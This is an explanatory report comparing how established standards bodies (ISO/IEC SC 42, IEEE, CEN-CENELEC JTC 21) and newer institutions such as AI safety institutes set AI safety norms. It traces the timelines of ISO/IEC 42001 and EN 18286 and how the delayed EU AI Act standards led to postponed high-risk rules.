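# Established standards bodies and new institutions in setting AI safety norms

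## Who writes AI safety norms, and how their records can be compared

AI safety norms are written expectations of how developers should build, test or manage artificial intelligence so that it does not cause serious harm. They range from formal international standards that took years of committee work to a few pages of advice from a government laboratory or a company's promise about its own models. Established standards bodies publish technical documents under fixed rules for participation, comment and voting, and have had an international committee for AI since 2017. Newer organisations, most of them founded in 2023 or later, test models, publish guidance and develop practices agreed among companies.

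The output of the two groups now overlaps. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi drew on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards and found that guidance, benchmarks and technical reports from the newer organisations often function much as formal standards do. Interviewees also said they were overwhelmed by the number of options. It is not obvious whether the newer organisations do the established bodies' work better or do different work, and answering that requires some agreed terms and common measures.

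### Standards, laws, guidelines, codes and pledges

A technical standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Under the definition shared by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, a recognised body must also approve the document, and the document must rest on consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, not necessarily unanimity. To reach it under ISO's procedural rules, drafters must resolve substantial objections.

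Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* uses the term "technical regulation" for documents with which compliance is mandatory. The agreement is also looser than ISO because it covers documents that are not based on consensus. A government can make a standard mandatory by writing it into law. The EU takes a milder approach with harmonised standards, under which firms that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply with the law.

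A guideline is advice that its publisher can issue without outside approval and that nobody has undertaken to follow. A code of practice sets out recommended practices for a particular trade or group of firms, and some codes invite firms to sign. A company pledge is a statement that a developer makes about its own conduct and can rewrite alone. Frontier safety frameworks are pledges in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Croatian standards body's glossary, HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, groups standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations under the heading "normative document". The word "norm" is broader and also covers a laboratory's guidance and a company's pledge.

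### The bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national standards bodies and run their information technology work through a joint committee, JTC 1. Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Countries cast the votes, and SC 42 had 31 participating members in December 2020, by ISO's count, and 48 by the time of ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

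The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which individual experts do much of the drafting of standards. Its AI standards include IEEE 7003-2024, which sets out processes for dealing with bias.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) began with telephone networks and now also writes on the security of AI. Companies can join it directly.

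CEN and CENELEC are two European committees of national standards bodies. ITU reports that their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. Its main task is to write the standards that support the EU's AI Act.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a laboratory within the US Department of Commerce. It publishes more guidance than standards, usually after inviting public comment on a draft.

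AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The first appeared in 2023. Britain's (AISI) opened that year as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change came after Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA is revising its vocabulary under the same order, according to its page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen 2024, since updated). CAISSI's documents now use "SI" in place of "AI".

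The Frontier Model Forum is a consortium of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It publishes technical reports on safety practice.

These bodies divide only roughly into old and new. NIST is the older institution, but it works by publishing drafts for comment, which makes it closer to a safety institute than to an ISO committee. It also houses CAISSI, which began as a safety institute but also works on standards, as the older bodies do. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and works with NIST staff to help industry write voluntary standards and to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

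Links between the established standards bodies and the new institutions are patchy. ISO lists 29 outside organisations in liaison with SC 42, including IEEE, ETSI and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any AI safety institute is on the list. This fits Roberts and Ziosi's judgement that relations between standards committees and the institutes appear weak, although government experts can also take part through their national delegations.

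### Five criteria

Speed should be measured in two ways. The first is the number of months from the formal start of work to publication. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months, but a lot can happen before the official start. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for the processes by which an organisation manages its AI. According to the meeting records of ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. Counting from the creation of the advisory group would add twelve months to the total. The count should start when a body approves the project or, if there is no such approval, when it first announces the work. This rule somewhat favours organisations that draft in private, because it leaves out their preparation time.

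The second clock starts at the same time as the first and stops when a law or contract requiring compliance takes effect, or when a firm obtains a certificate or publicly describes how it applies the norm. The two clocks can give very different readings. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that few firms take up international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. A pledge is published and committed to on the same day, so only evidence of later conduct can stop the second clock. No public dataset records who uses which standards, so many norms have no reliable stopping date, and a missing date is only weak evidence that a norm has been neglected.

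A norm's technical depth is how much of a test a competent engineer could run from its text alone. A shallow norm requires a process, such as a risk review, and leaves the content to the firm. A deeper one specifies what to measure and how, and the deepest also set a threshold. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards, which guide rules and processes, from technical specifications, which set detailed requirements. MLCommons's safety benchmarks could supply the detail for an evaluation step that a standard only outlines. Depth also depends on the system under test. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 document on unwanted bias, contains statistical metrics but does not focus on large language models. Those models produce open-ended text, whereas much of the established work on bias deals with systems that sort cases into categories.

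A detailed text may still not make models safer. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, considers how to find out whether such documents work. According to GovCIO Media's summary, *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, AI standards often lack clear metrics, and the report proposes using a "theory of change", a stated chain of steps from the standard to its intended result. Until evaluations of that kind exist, depth measures only how detailed a document is.

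A norm is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept how it was made. Trade law offers a checklist for this, the six principles for international standards that a WTO committee agreed in 2000. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* lists them as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the concerns of developing countries. Weiss (2016) takes the decision to mean that the process makes a standard international, whatever the body's name. On that reading, a young institute could do better than an old committee. The evidence to look for is whether outsiders could see the draft, comment on it, get an answer, and vote or appeal. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) accepts that private standards may be valid for their purpose but says they do not follow these principles.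 ISO has a stake in that claim, but it is easy enough to check case by case.

Capture means steering a rule-making body towards the interests of those it should constrain or of a political patron. Because capture seldom leaves direct proof, it is more practical to compare bodies by their risk of capture, which depends on who funds them, employs their drafters, appoints their leaders and can change their mandates. A text that changed in one party's favour after that party intervened would be stronger evidence. Some interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies place experts in several national committees and so influence more than one country's vote at ISO. CAISI is exposed to a political patron. According to NIST (2025), the Commerce Secretary, acting under President Trump's direction, planned to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The centre's present mandate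 includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Neither fact proves that anyone has distorted a particular norm.

International reach can be formal or practical. Formally, the WTO calls a body international only if its membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and regional if it is open to only some. ISO is international by this test, while CEN and CENELEC are regional. The label matters somewhat because WTO rules encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions. Open membership also brings rival countries into the same meetings. The list for JTC 1's plenary in São Paulo in May 2026 has 25 participating countries, including the United States, China and Russia (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Practical reach is the number of jurisdictions whose laws,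 regulators or public buyers use a norm, and the number of firms that follow it outside its home country.

### Adopted, delayed or dropped

A published norm counts as adopted only once a law or contract requires it, or once there is public evidence that a firm applies it. Because a company signs a pledge at the outset, a pledge counts only once there is evidence that the company acted on it.

A norm is delayed when it misses a deadline set by its authors or by the law it supports. A project planned for three years that takes three years is on time, even if it is slow. A norm is dropped when its authors withdraw or cancel it, or when a successor text leaves the requirement out. Renaming a norm does not count as dropping it, and an inactive draft counts as delayed until someone decides whether to continue it. The categories can overlap, because a late norm may still be used.

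### Why a raw comparison misleads

The newer bodies would win easily on the first clock, in large part because of the kind of document they write. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using AI, for instance to attempt a cyberattack. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comment on the draft until 22 February 2027, a period of 90 days. An earlier draft on automated benchmark tests went through the same procedure, with the aim of "voluntary adoption", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No country votes on either text, whereas an SC 42 project has to deal with substantial objections from any of 48 national delegations. Guidance notes also tend to be shorter. The first clock reflects how many people can delay a document at least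 as much as how hard its writers work.

An institution's record also depends on how freely it can choose its subjects. A laboratory can write about the tests it already knows how to run, while JTC 21 has to write what the European Commission asked for, whether or not the science is ready. Counting failures will also make formal bodies look more prone to dropping projects than they are, because SC 42's projects and ballots leave a public trail, while a company or an institute can abandon an internal draft without anyone outside hearing of it.

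Roberts and Ziosi would leave well-understood "trailing-edge" problems to the standards bodies and "leading-edge" technical detail to institutes and consortia. If that division is right, a slow committee may be doing the work suited to it. But their evidence comes from a single case, fairness in language models, which they do not present as representative. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise across borders. One interviewee said that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for fair selection would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Tests for dangerous capabilities probably raise fewer such conflicts, but their methods may become outdated faster, so it is unclear whether they suit standards bodies better or worse than fairness does.

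It is fairer to compare documents that do the same job. ISO publishes lighter documents than full standards, including technical specifications for subjects on which experts do not yet agree, and these are a better match for an institute's guidance. Roberts and Ziosi expect even these to come out far more slowly than the newer bodies' documents, though they base this on interviews and do not time matched pairs. Where no good pair exists, the second clock is the safer guide, provided that legal duties and voluntary use are recorded separately.

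## ISO, IEC and IEEE: standards made by countries and by individual experts

At ISO and IEC, only countries vote, each through one national body, such as ANSI in the United States or BSI in Britain. Experts draft the standards, and most join through those national bodies. At IEEE, individual professionals or companies write the standards and vote on them, without national delegations. IEEE's best-known AI standards still took longer than ISO's, which suggests that national voting is not the main reason formal standards take years.

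### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC set out their procedure in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. A single edition for both organisations took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced several separate supplements, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026). Projects finished before then followed earlier rules, but the voting thresholds for the main ballot have not changed since at least ISO's (2020) guide to committee work.

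A committee has participating members, which commit to the work, and observing members, which follow it. The table shows what has to happen at each stage.

| Stage | Document | Who decides, and how | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee agrees to study a subject | Up to 24 months |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of participating members voting approve, and at least five supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened |
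| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group reach consensus | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | Countries comment and the chair judges consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | Two-thirds of participating members voting approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | Same thresholds as at enquiry | 6 weeks |
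| Publication | International Standard | The central offices correct and publish the text | 6 weeks |

National bodies and some outside organisations in liaison with a committee can propose projects. The OECD, for instance, proposed one that SC 42 took on. Liaison organisations can comment and send experts but cannot vote. The fullest kind of liaison is limited to not-for-profit organisations with a membership open worldwide or across a broad region. A government AI safety institute has no such membership, which may help to explain why none is on SC 42's list of liaison organisations.

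A country that votes against a proposal has to give a reason, or its vote does not count. Five countries (four in small committees) must supply experts, a rule meant to ensure that somebody will do the work. The experts then write until they agree on a working draft.

Countries have their main opportunity to change the technical content at the committee draft stage. India forms its view of SC 42 drafts in a "mirror committee" called LITD 30, according to BIS, its national standards body. Within four weeks of the comment deadline, the secretariat compiles the comments and proposes a next step, which may be a meeting, a revised draft or a move to the enquiry stage. If two participating members object to going ahead without a meeting, the committee must hold one. The committee must also respond to every comment, though it need not accept any.

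The chair decides when the committee has reached consensus. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto. If an important interest remains opposed, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but may proceed if that fails. If consensus is in doubt, the chair can rely on a two-thirds vote. In practice, SC 42 seems to settle most disputes before they reach a formal decision. It passed 34 resolutions at its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) describes them as unanimous unless otherwise noted.

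The two thresholds at the enquiry stage can give different results. SC 42 had 49 participating members in September 2025. If all of them voted and no other country did, the first rule would require 33 votes in favour and so allow 16 against, but the second would allow only 12. Thirteen countries could therefore block a draft that the other 36 supported. National bodies outside the participating membership can also vote at this stage, but their votes count only towards the second rule. Neither rule counts abstentions or negative votes without technical comments.

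If a draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If the comments lead to technical changes, the text goes to a final ballot or to a second enquiry vote of eight weeks. A committee whose draft fails can revise it, take it back to the committee stage, turn it into a technical specification or cancel the project. At the final ballot, countries can only accept or reject the text, and the committee keeps any technical comments for the next revision.

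### Where the time goes

Some of the delay is built into the procedure. If a project needs only one committee draft and passes each vote at the first attempt, countries have 38 weeks to vote and comment: 12 on the proposal, 8 on the committee draft, 12 at enquiry and 6 on the final draft. The limits for administrative work add up to 54 weeks. The secretariat may take 4 weeks to compile comments, 16 to submit the enquiry draft and another 16 to prepare the final text. The central offices then have 12 weeks to send it out and 6 to publish it.

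Together these come to 92 weeks, or about 21 months, not counting drafting. An efficient secretariat can shorten this by doing its part faster. Halving every voting period would save only 19 weeks.

Extra drafts are the other main source of delay. Each new committee draft needs at least eight weeks of consultation, and the rules set no limit on the number of drafts. But the central offices automatically cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage after 30 months or the final ballot stage after 36. A committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Time spent as a preliminary work item does not count toward these limits, so a committee with a difficult subject has some reason to stay in the preliminary stage for as long as it can.

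Insiders also describe delays that do not appear in the rules. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said newcomers reopened questions on which a group had almost agreed. Many participants could not attend consistently, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Attempts to make the committees more inclusive had therefore slowed them down. This is direct testimony about AI standards work, but the interviewees did not say how many months these delays added to any particular project.

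SC 42 has also reported strain from its growth. Its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists the training of new editors, quality control and "call fatigue" among the committee's challenges. A year later, the committee reported new training modules for editors and a survey of national bodies about their difficulties. It did not attribute any late standard to these problems.

The public record often shows that a project was delayed but not why. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), lists a due date of 19 August 2023, but the standard came out four months later, on 20 December. Overloaded editors, slow comments or a queue at the central offices could each explain the delay.

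There are quicker routes. A technical specification can skip the committee and enquiry stages and go from a working draft to a single eight-week ballot, where it needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote. A simple majority can start work on a "publicly available specification" to meet an urgent market need, and a committee can adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. Roberts and Ziosi warn that faster procedures bring less scrutiny and so a greater risk of corporate capture.

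### ISO/IEC 42001 and the standard for its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers an organisation's processes and sets no performance level for its models. It was the first such standard for AI, according to ISO (2023). SC 42 approved the project plan in October 2020, and ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December 2023. The process took 38 months from approval to publication, or 50 including the advisory group's preparatory year.

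Part of that time went on a second ballot. Under the 2020 guide, a draft that passed the enquiry vote went straight to publication unless the committee's leaders chose to add a final vote. ISO/IEC 42001 had a final draft, ISO/IEC (2023), so it took the longer route. Under today's limits, the extra step can take 18 weeks, with 12 to send out the text and six to vote on it. The leaders most likely added it because comments at the enquiry stage had led to technical changes, but that is an inference from the rules. The pandemic may also have lengthened the process. SC 42 held its fifth to tenth plenary meetings online, during much of the drafting. Remote meetings may have made agreement harder, or they may have helped by letting more people attend.

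Companies were using the standard by 2024. Roberts and Ziosi cite Infosys, an Indian technology services company, as a user in that year, and the AI developer Anthropic in 2025. Among companies that build or supply large models, Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic did so in January 2025. Anthropic's announcement came 51 months after SC 42 approved the project, and 38 of those months passed before the standard was published. The remaining 13 months is fairly short for a voluntary standard with no legal backing.

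An organisation that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body to audit its management system. ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what such a body needs to know and do when the system concerns AI. SC 42 was still working on it in October 2024, according to IEC, and published it in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. The first auditors therefore had to rely on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Their certificates may have been sound, but customers had less assurance that different auditors would look for the same things. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) gives this problem as a reason for ISO/IEC 42006.

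One practical reason to certify an organisation rather than its models, according to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, is that developers change language models so often that a certificate for one version could lose its value soon after an auditor issued it. A company's procedures change more slowly. But a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence about how a developer manages risk, and only indirect evidence about whether any given model is safe.

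European standards bodies have adopted the 2023 international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as EN ISO/IEC 42001. The Slovenian version, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), appeared in May 2026, almost two and a half years after the international edition.

### What SC 42 has produced since 2018

SC 42 published little at first, but its output has grown steadily. In December 2020, more than two and a half years after its first meeting, the committee had six published documents and 22 in progress, by ISO's count. By September 2024 it had published 32 and had 44 active projects. A year later it had published 40 and had 61 active projects. A catalogue entry for the committee from about June 2026 lists 46 published standards.

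These totals include documents of different weight. Of the eight that SC 42 published in the year to September 2025, four were full international standards: two companions to ISO/IEC 42001, on impact assessment and auditors, and two standards on data quality. Two were technical specifications, on unwanted bias and on explaining how models reach their outputs, and two were technical reports, on the environmental effects of AI and on its benefits. Technical reports give information but contain no requirements, so a developer cannot comply with one.

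The impact assessment standard, ISO/IEC 42005, was already an enquiry draft in September 2024 and was published in May 2025. Going from the start of the main ballot to publication therefore took at least eight months, even though the experts had already written most of it.

The committee is starting projects faster than it finishes them. It added 23 projects and published 12 documents in one year, then added 17 and published eight the next. At eight a year, the 61 active projects would take more than seven years to complete, far longer than the 36-month limit allows. To finish them all in three years, the committee would need to publish about 20 documents a year. Otherwise it will have to drop projects or use extensions. This is a rough calculation, since the count may include some projects that are exempt from the limit, but all 61 seem unlikely to stay on schedule.

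The most relevant work for frontier AI is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing that SC 42 is developing with SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee for software engineering. The 2024 plan had eight parts. Two took over existing projects, an overview of testing AI systems and a document on verification and validation. Part 7 was to cover "exploratory testing" of language models, or red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The committee was still discussing whether to propose Part 7 as a project.

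The plan for part 8 has changed since then. In 2024, it was to cover the capabilities of testing tools. In the 2025 plan, it covered machine-learning systems that continue to learn after release, with a horizon of five years or more. By May 2026, part 8 was a document on benchmarking and red teaming of language models, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). The document's editor, James Gealy, works for SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks.

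The changes of number make the first clock hard to read. SC 42 was discussing red teaming of language models in September 2024. Counted from then, the subject had been on its agenda for 20 months by the time of Z/Yen's interview, and the work was still with an editor. The second clock cannot stop until there is a text to apply. No public document explains the changes. Language models may simply have become more urgent than the committee expected, in which case the changes are a sign of flexibility as much as of delay.

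Gealy was also in charge of a second document, a preliminary work item on safety across AI models, systems and applications. This is the closest that SC 42 has come to a general standard for AI safety, but it is at the earliest stage and may never become a project. If the item was new in May 2026, the rules allow the committee to wait until 2028 to make a formal proposal and then take until 2031 to reach the final ballot, or 2032 with an extension. The committee could go much faster, especially if it settled for a technical specification.

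Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the standards process. These companies had no tradition of taking part and little incentive to learn, because their models, unlike internet equipment, work without common standards. If they are still absent, the committee will have to write about testing frontier models without much help from people who do it every day.

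### IEEE and the 7000 series

ITU describes IEEE as "practitioner-driven". An IEEE technical committee asks the IEEE standards board to authorise a project, and a volunteer working group then writes the draft. In some projects each participant is an individual, and in others each is a company or other organisation with one vote. For a draft to pass, at least 75% of the balloting group must return their votes, and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no must approve. This approval threshold is equivalent to ISO's rule that no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative, but the voters are different.

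IEEE launched the 7000 series in 2016 to address ethical questions in the design of autonomous and intelligent systems. The lead standard, IEEE 7000, guides engineers in identifying the values of the people a system affects and tracing those values through to the design. ITU dates the standard to 15 September 2021, about five years after the series was launched. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months.

IEEE approved the rest of the series at uneven intervals. IEEE 7010, on measuring effects on human well-being, came first, in 2020. Standards on transparency (7001), employers' handling of data (7005) and shared concepts for ethical robotics (7007) followed in 2021, and one on data privacy (7002) in 2022. In 2024 IEEE approved standards on bias (7003), fail-safe design (7009) and systems that imitate empathy (7014). The project on bias had begun about seven years earlier, in 2017, and language models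 became the most prominent kind of AI while it was under way.

Other early projects had produced no standard by the end of 2024. They include P7006, on software agents that manage a person's data, and P7008, on systems that nudge people's behaviour (the "P" marks an unfinished project). IEEE authorises a project for up to four years, after which the group has to ask for an extension or let the project lapse.

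The reasons the series took so long are mostly inferred. Volunteers with other jobs wrote the drafts, and no law set a deadline. The subjects were also hard. Many of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that standards bodies, which are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds, are equipped for questions about values such as fairness. This explanation fits the 7000 series well because almost every project in it involves such a question. It would also explain why replacing countries with individual experts did not make the work faster. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids many of these disputes by leaving the content of decisions to the organisation, so the difference between 38 months and five years partly reflects how hard the subjects were.

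There is less evidence of use for the IEEE 7000 series than for ISO/IEC 42001. The clearest sign of recognition came in 2022, when ISO and IEC adopted the text of IEEE 7000 as a joint standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The IEEE document thus gained the backing of the country-based system about a year after its publication. But adoption by another standards body does not show that any developer has changed its practice. It would not be surprising if the series were little known among frontier developers, because IEEE planned most of it before large language models existed. IEEE has a separate project on those models, P3419, which Roberts and Ziosi described in 2025 as a future set of criteria for evaluating them.

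## The EU AI Act: late committee standards and a code of practice

A late ISO or IEEE standard upsets no legal timetable, but in the European Union a late standard can leave companies with legal duties and no agreed way to show they have met them. The EU's AI Act has caused this problem on a large scale. The European Commission wanted standards on ten subjects by April 2025, but by late October 2026 only one standard had full legal effect. Under the same Act, appointed experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in less than a year.

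### How a standard acquires legal effect

The AI Act puts most of its detailed duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI system that serves as a safety component of a product under those laws can also be high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and allow human oversight, among other things. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards, as EU product law has done for decades.

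The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the European Commission specifies the legal requirements the standards should cover. CEN and CENELEC give the work to JTC 21. Once a working group has a draft, national standards bodies invite comments and vote on it, a stage called the public enquiry. A formal vote on the revised text normally follows. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

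Citation gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must prove that a system falls short. In its amended request, the European Commission limits this presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A company that follows a standard on quality management, for example, still needs separate evidence that its training data are good enough.

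Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, and companies can demonstrate compliance in other ways. But Smith, a specialist in AI standards, notes that the alternatives are more complex and costly. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to follow a harmonised standard than to follow ISO/IEC 42001.

The Commission also has more influence over these standards than any single government has at ISO. It writes the request, its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, and it can refuse to cite the result.

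### The request and the missed deadlines

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The request covered risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21 had 23 months for these ten subjects, while ISO allows 18 to 36 months for a single standard.

The committee had even less time in practice, because the AI Act was still a proposal in May 2023. The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024, which left the committee nine months to write standards based on settled wording.

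JTC 21 missed the deadline, and the Commission updated its request in June 2025. Official sources give different dates for the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives August 2025 and describes that deadline as missed too. A timeline from the Council of the European Union gives August 2026. One standard came out in July 2026, so it was late only if the deadline was August 2025. The others missed both dates.

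### The October 2025 measures

On 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee the standards programme, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The freeze was to last until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group reviews.

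The boards went further at a meeting on 14–16 October. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard after a positive enquiry vote, without a formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

Some experts in the working groups objected. ETUC reports their "concerns" without detail and says the committee's chair prepared an implementation plan to take account of them. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation rules and governance.

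The likely reasons for objecting are fairly clear from the measures. A working group normally develops a draft together, but under the new arrangement most members would receive a nearly finished text "for information and final comments". Experts who had followed the subject for years could lose most of their influence over the text. Dropping the formal vote would also remove the countries' last chance to reject it.

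CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They said that the small group would consolidate drafts, but working groups would still see each text and the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. If a standard skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication and address the enquiry comments in it.

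This addresses the complaint about openness better than the complaint about comments. Under the measures, a standard could gain legal effect with known faults, and companies would rely on it until the next edition, which could take years given JTC 21's record. But high-risk duties were then due to start in August 2026, and an imperfect standard may have looked better than none. Haste seems easier to justify for a standard on paperwork and responsibilities than for one on bias, where a mistake could do more harm.

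The Commission changed its own part of the process too. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, it confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry, as ETUC's December 2025 newsletter reports. This adds a step, but it also reduces the risk that countries will approve a standard that the Commission then refuses to cite. The cybersecurity draft showed why such a check might help. The Commission found that the text needed improvement before it could support a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. (ETSI, which works outside JTC 21, had already published an AI security specification of its own.)

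### One standard with legal effect

The first requested standard to reach the enquiry was prEN 18286, on quality management systems ("pr" marks a draft). The working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. The draft then failed the vote on both required measures, the number of national members in favour and their share of the population, and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter.

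The first standard that might have gone directly to publication therefore could not do so. The project editor proposed a response to each comment, and the group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the remaining disputes. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and this time the standard passed. Consensus in a working group is evidently a poor guide to how countries will vote, perhaps because the people who attend meetings often do not decide their country's position.

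If the countries had approved the draft in January, CEN and CENELEC could have published it without resolving those 1,288 comments. How much that would have mattered depends on how many of the comments were about substance. Either way, because the vote failed, the committee had to deal with them before companies started to rely on the text.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act at the end of July, but companies gained the presumption of conformity only with the October citation.

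EN 18286 covers many of the same topics as ISO/IEC 42001, and the October 2025 draft has an annex that compares the two. But the Commission asked for a new text because the international standard's goals and definitions do not match the AI Act's. In the European draft, quality means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC do not intend their own edition of ISO/IEC 42001 to give a presumption of conformity.

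Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counted 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development in July 2026. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which was not among the ten subjects the Commission had requested. The table shows the status of the requested work.

| Subject | Document | Latest stage on record |
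|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development in July 2026, after the committee had split one draft into three |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Final working group draft due to go to the Commission in early 2026 |
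| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026, after the rewrite |
| Bias and datasets | prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026; the target for sending them to the Commission was 15 June |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026; the enquiry had been planned for February |

On 21 October 2026 the European Parliament still listed every standard except EN 18286 as in development. The full set will therefore almost certainly miss its target of the fourth quarter of 2026. EN 18286 took nearly nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, the risk management standard in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) would appear in early 2027, although a positive enquiry vote could bring it forward. Drafts that had not reached the enquiry by summer 2026 would take longer.

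### How the delay changed the law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included amendments to the AI Act. One amendment would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start.

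The regulation postponed the start for the sensitive uses in Annex III by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the start for AI in the products covered by Annex I by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Under the Commission's first idea, the rules would have depended on the standards, so anyone who wanted to postpone the law could have done so by prolonging arguments in a technical committee. Fixed dates prevent this, but companies will face the same problem again if the standards are still missing in December 2027. The regulation requires the Commission to ensure that support is ready in time, though this cannot guarantee that the committee will agree on the standards by then.

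The regulation gives late standards as one reason for the postponement. Another was that member states had been slow to appoint authorities and set up their systems for assessing conformity. The Commission had presented the wider package as a way to reduce burdens on business, so some postponement might have happened even if JTC 21 had finished on time, although it would have been harder to justify.

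The postponement also has a lasting effect on which systems must comply. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could be exempt from rules that would have applied to it under the original timetable. AI products change often, which limits the effect, but 16 extra months of sales will still enlarge the exempt group.

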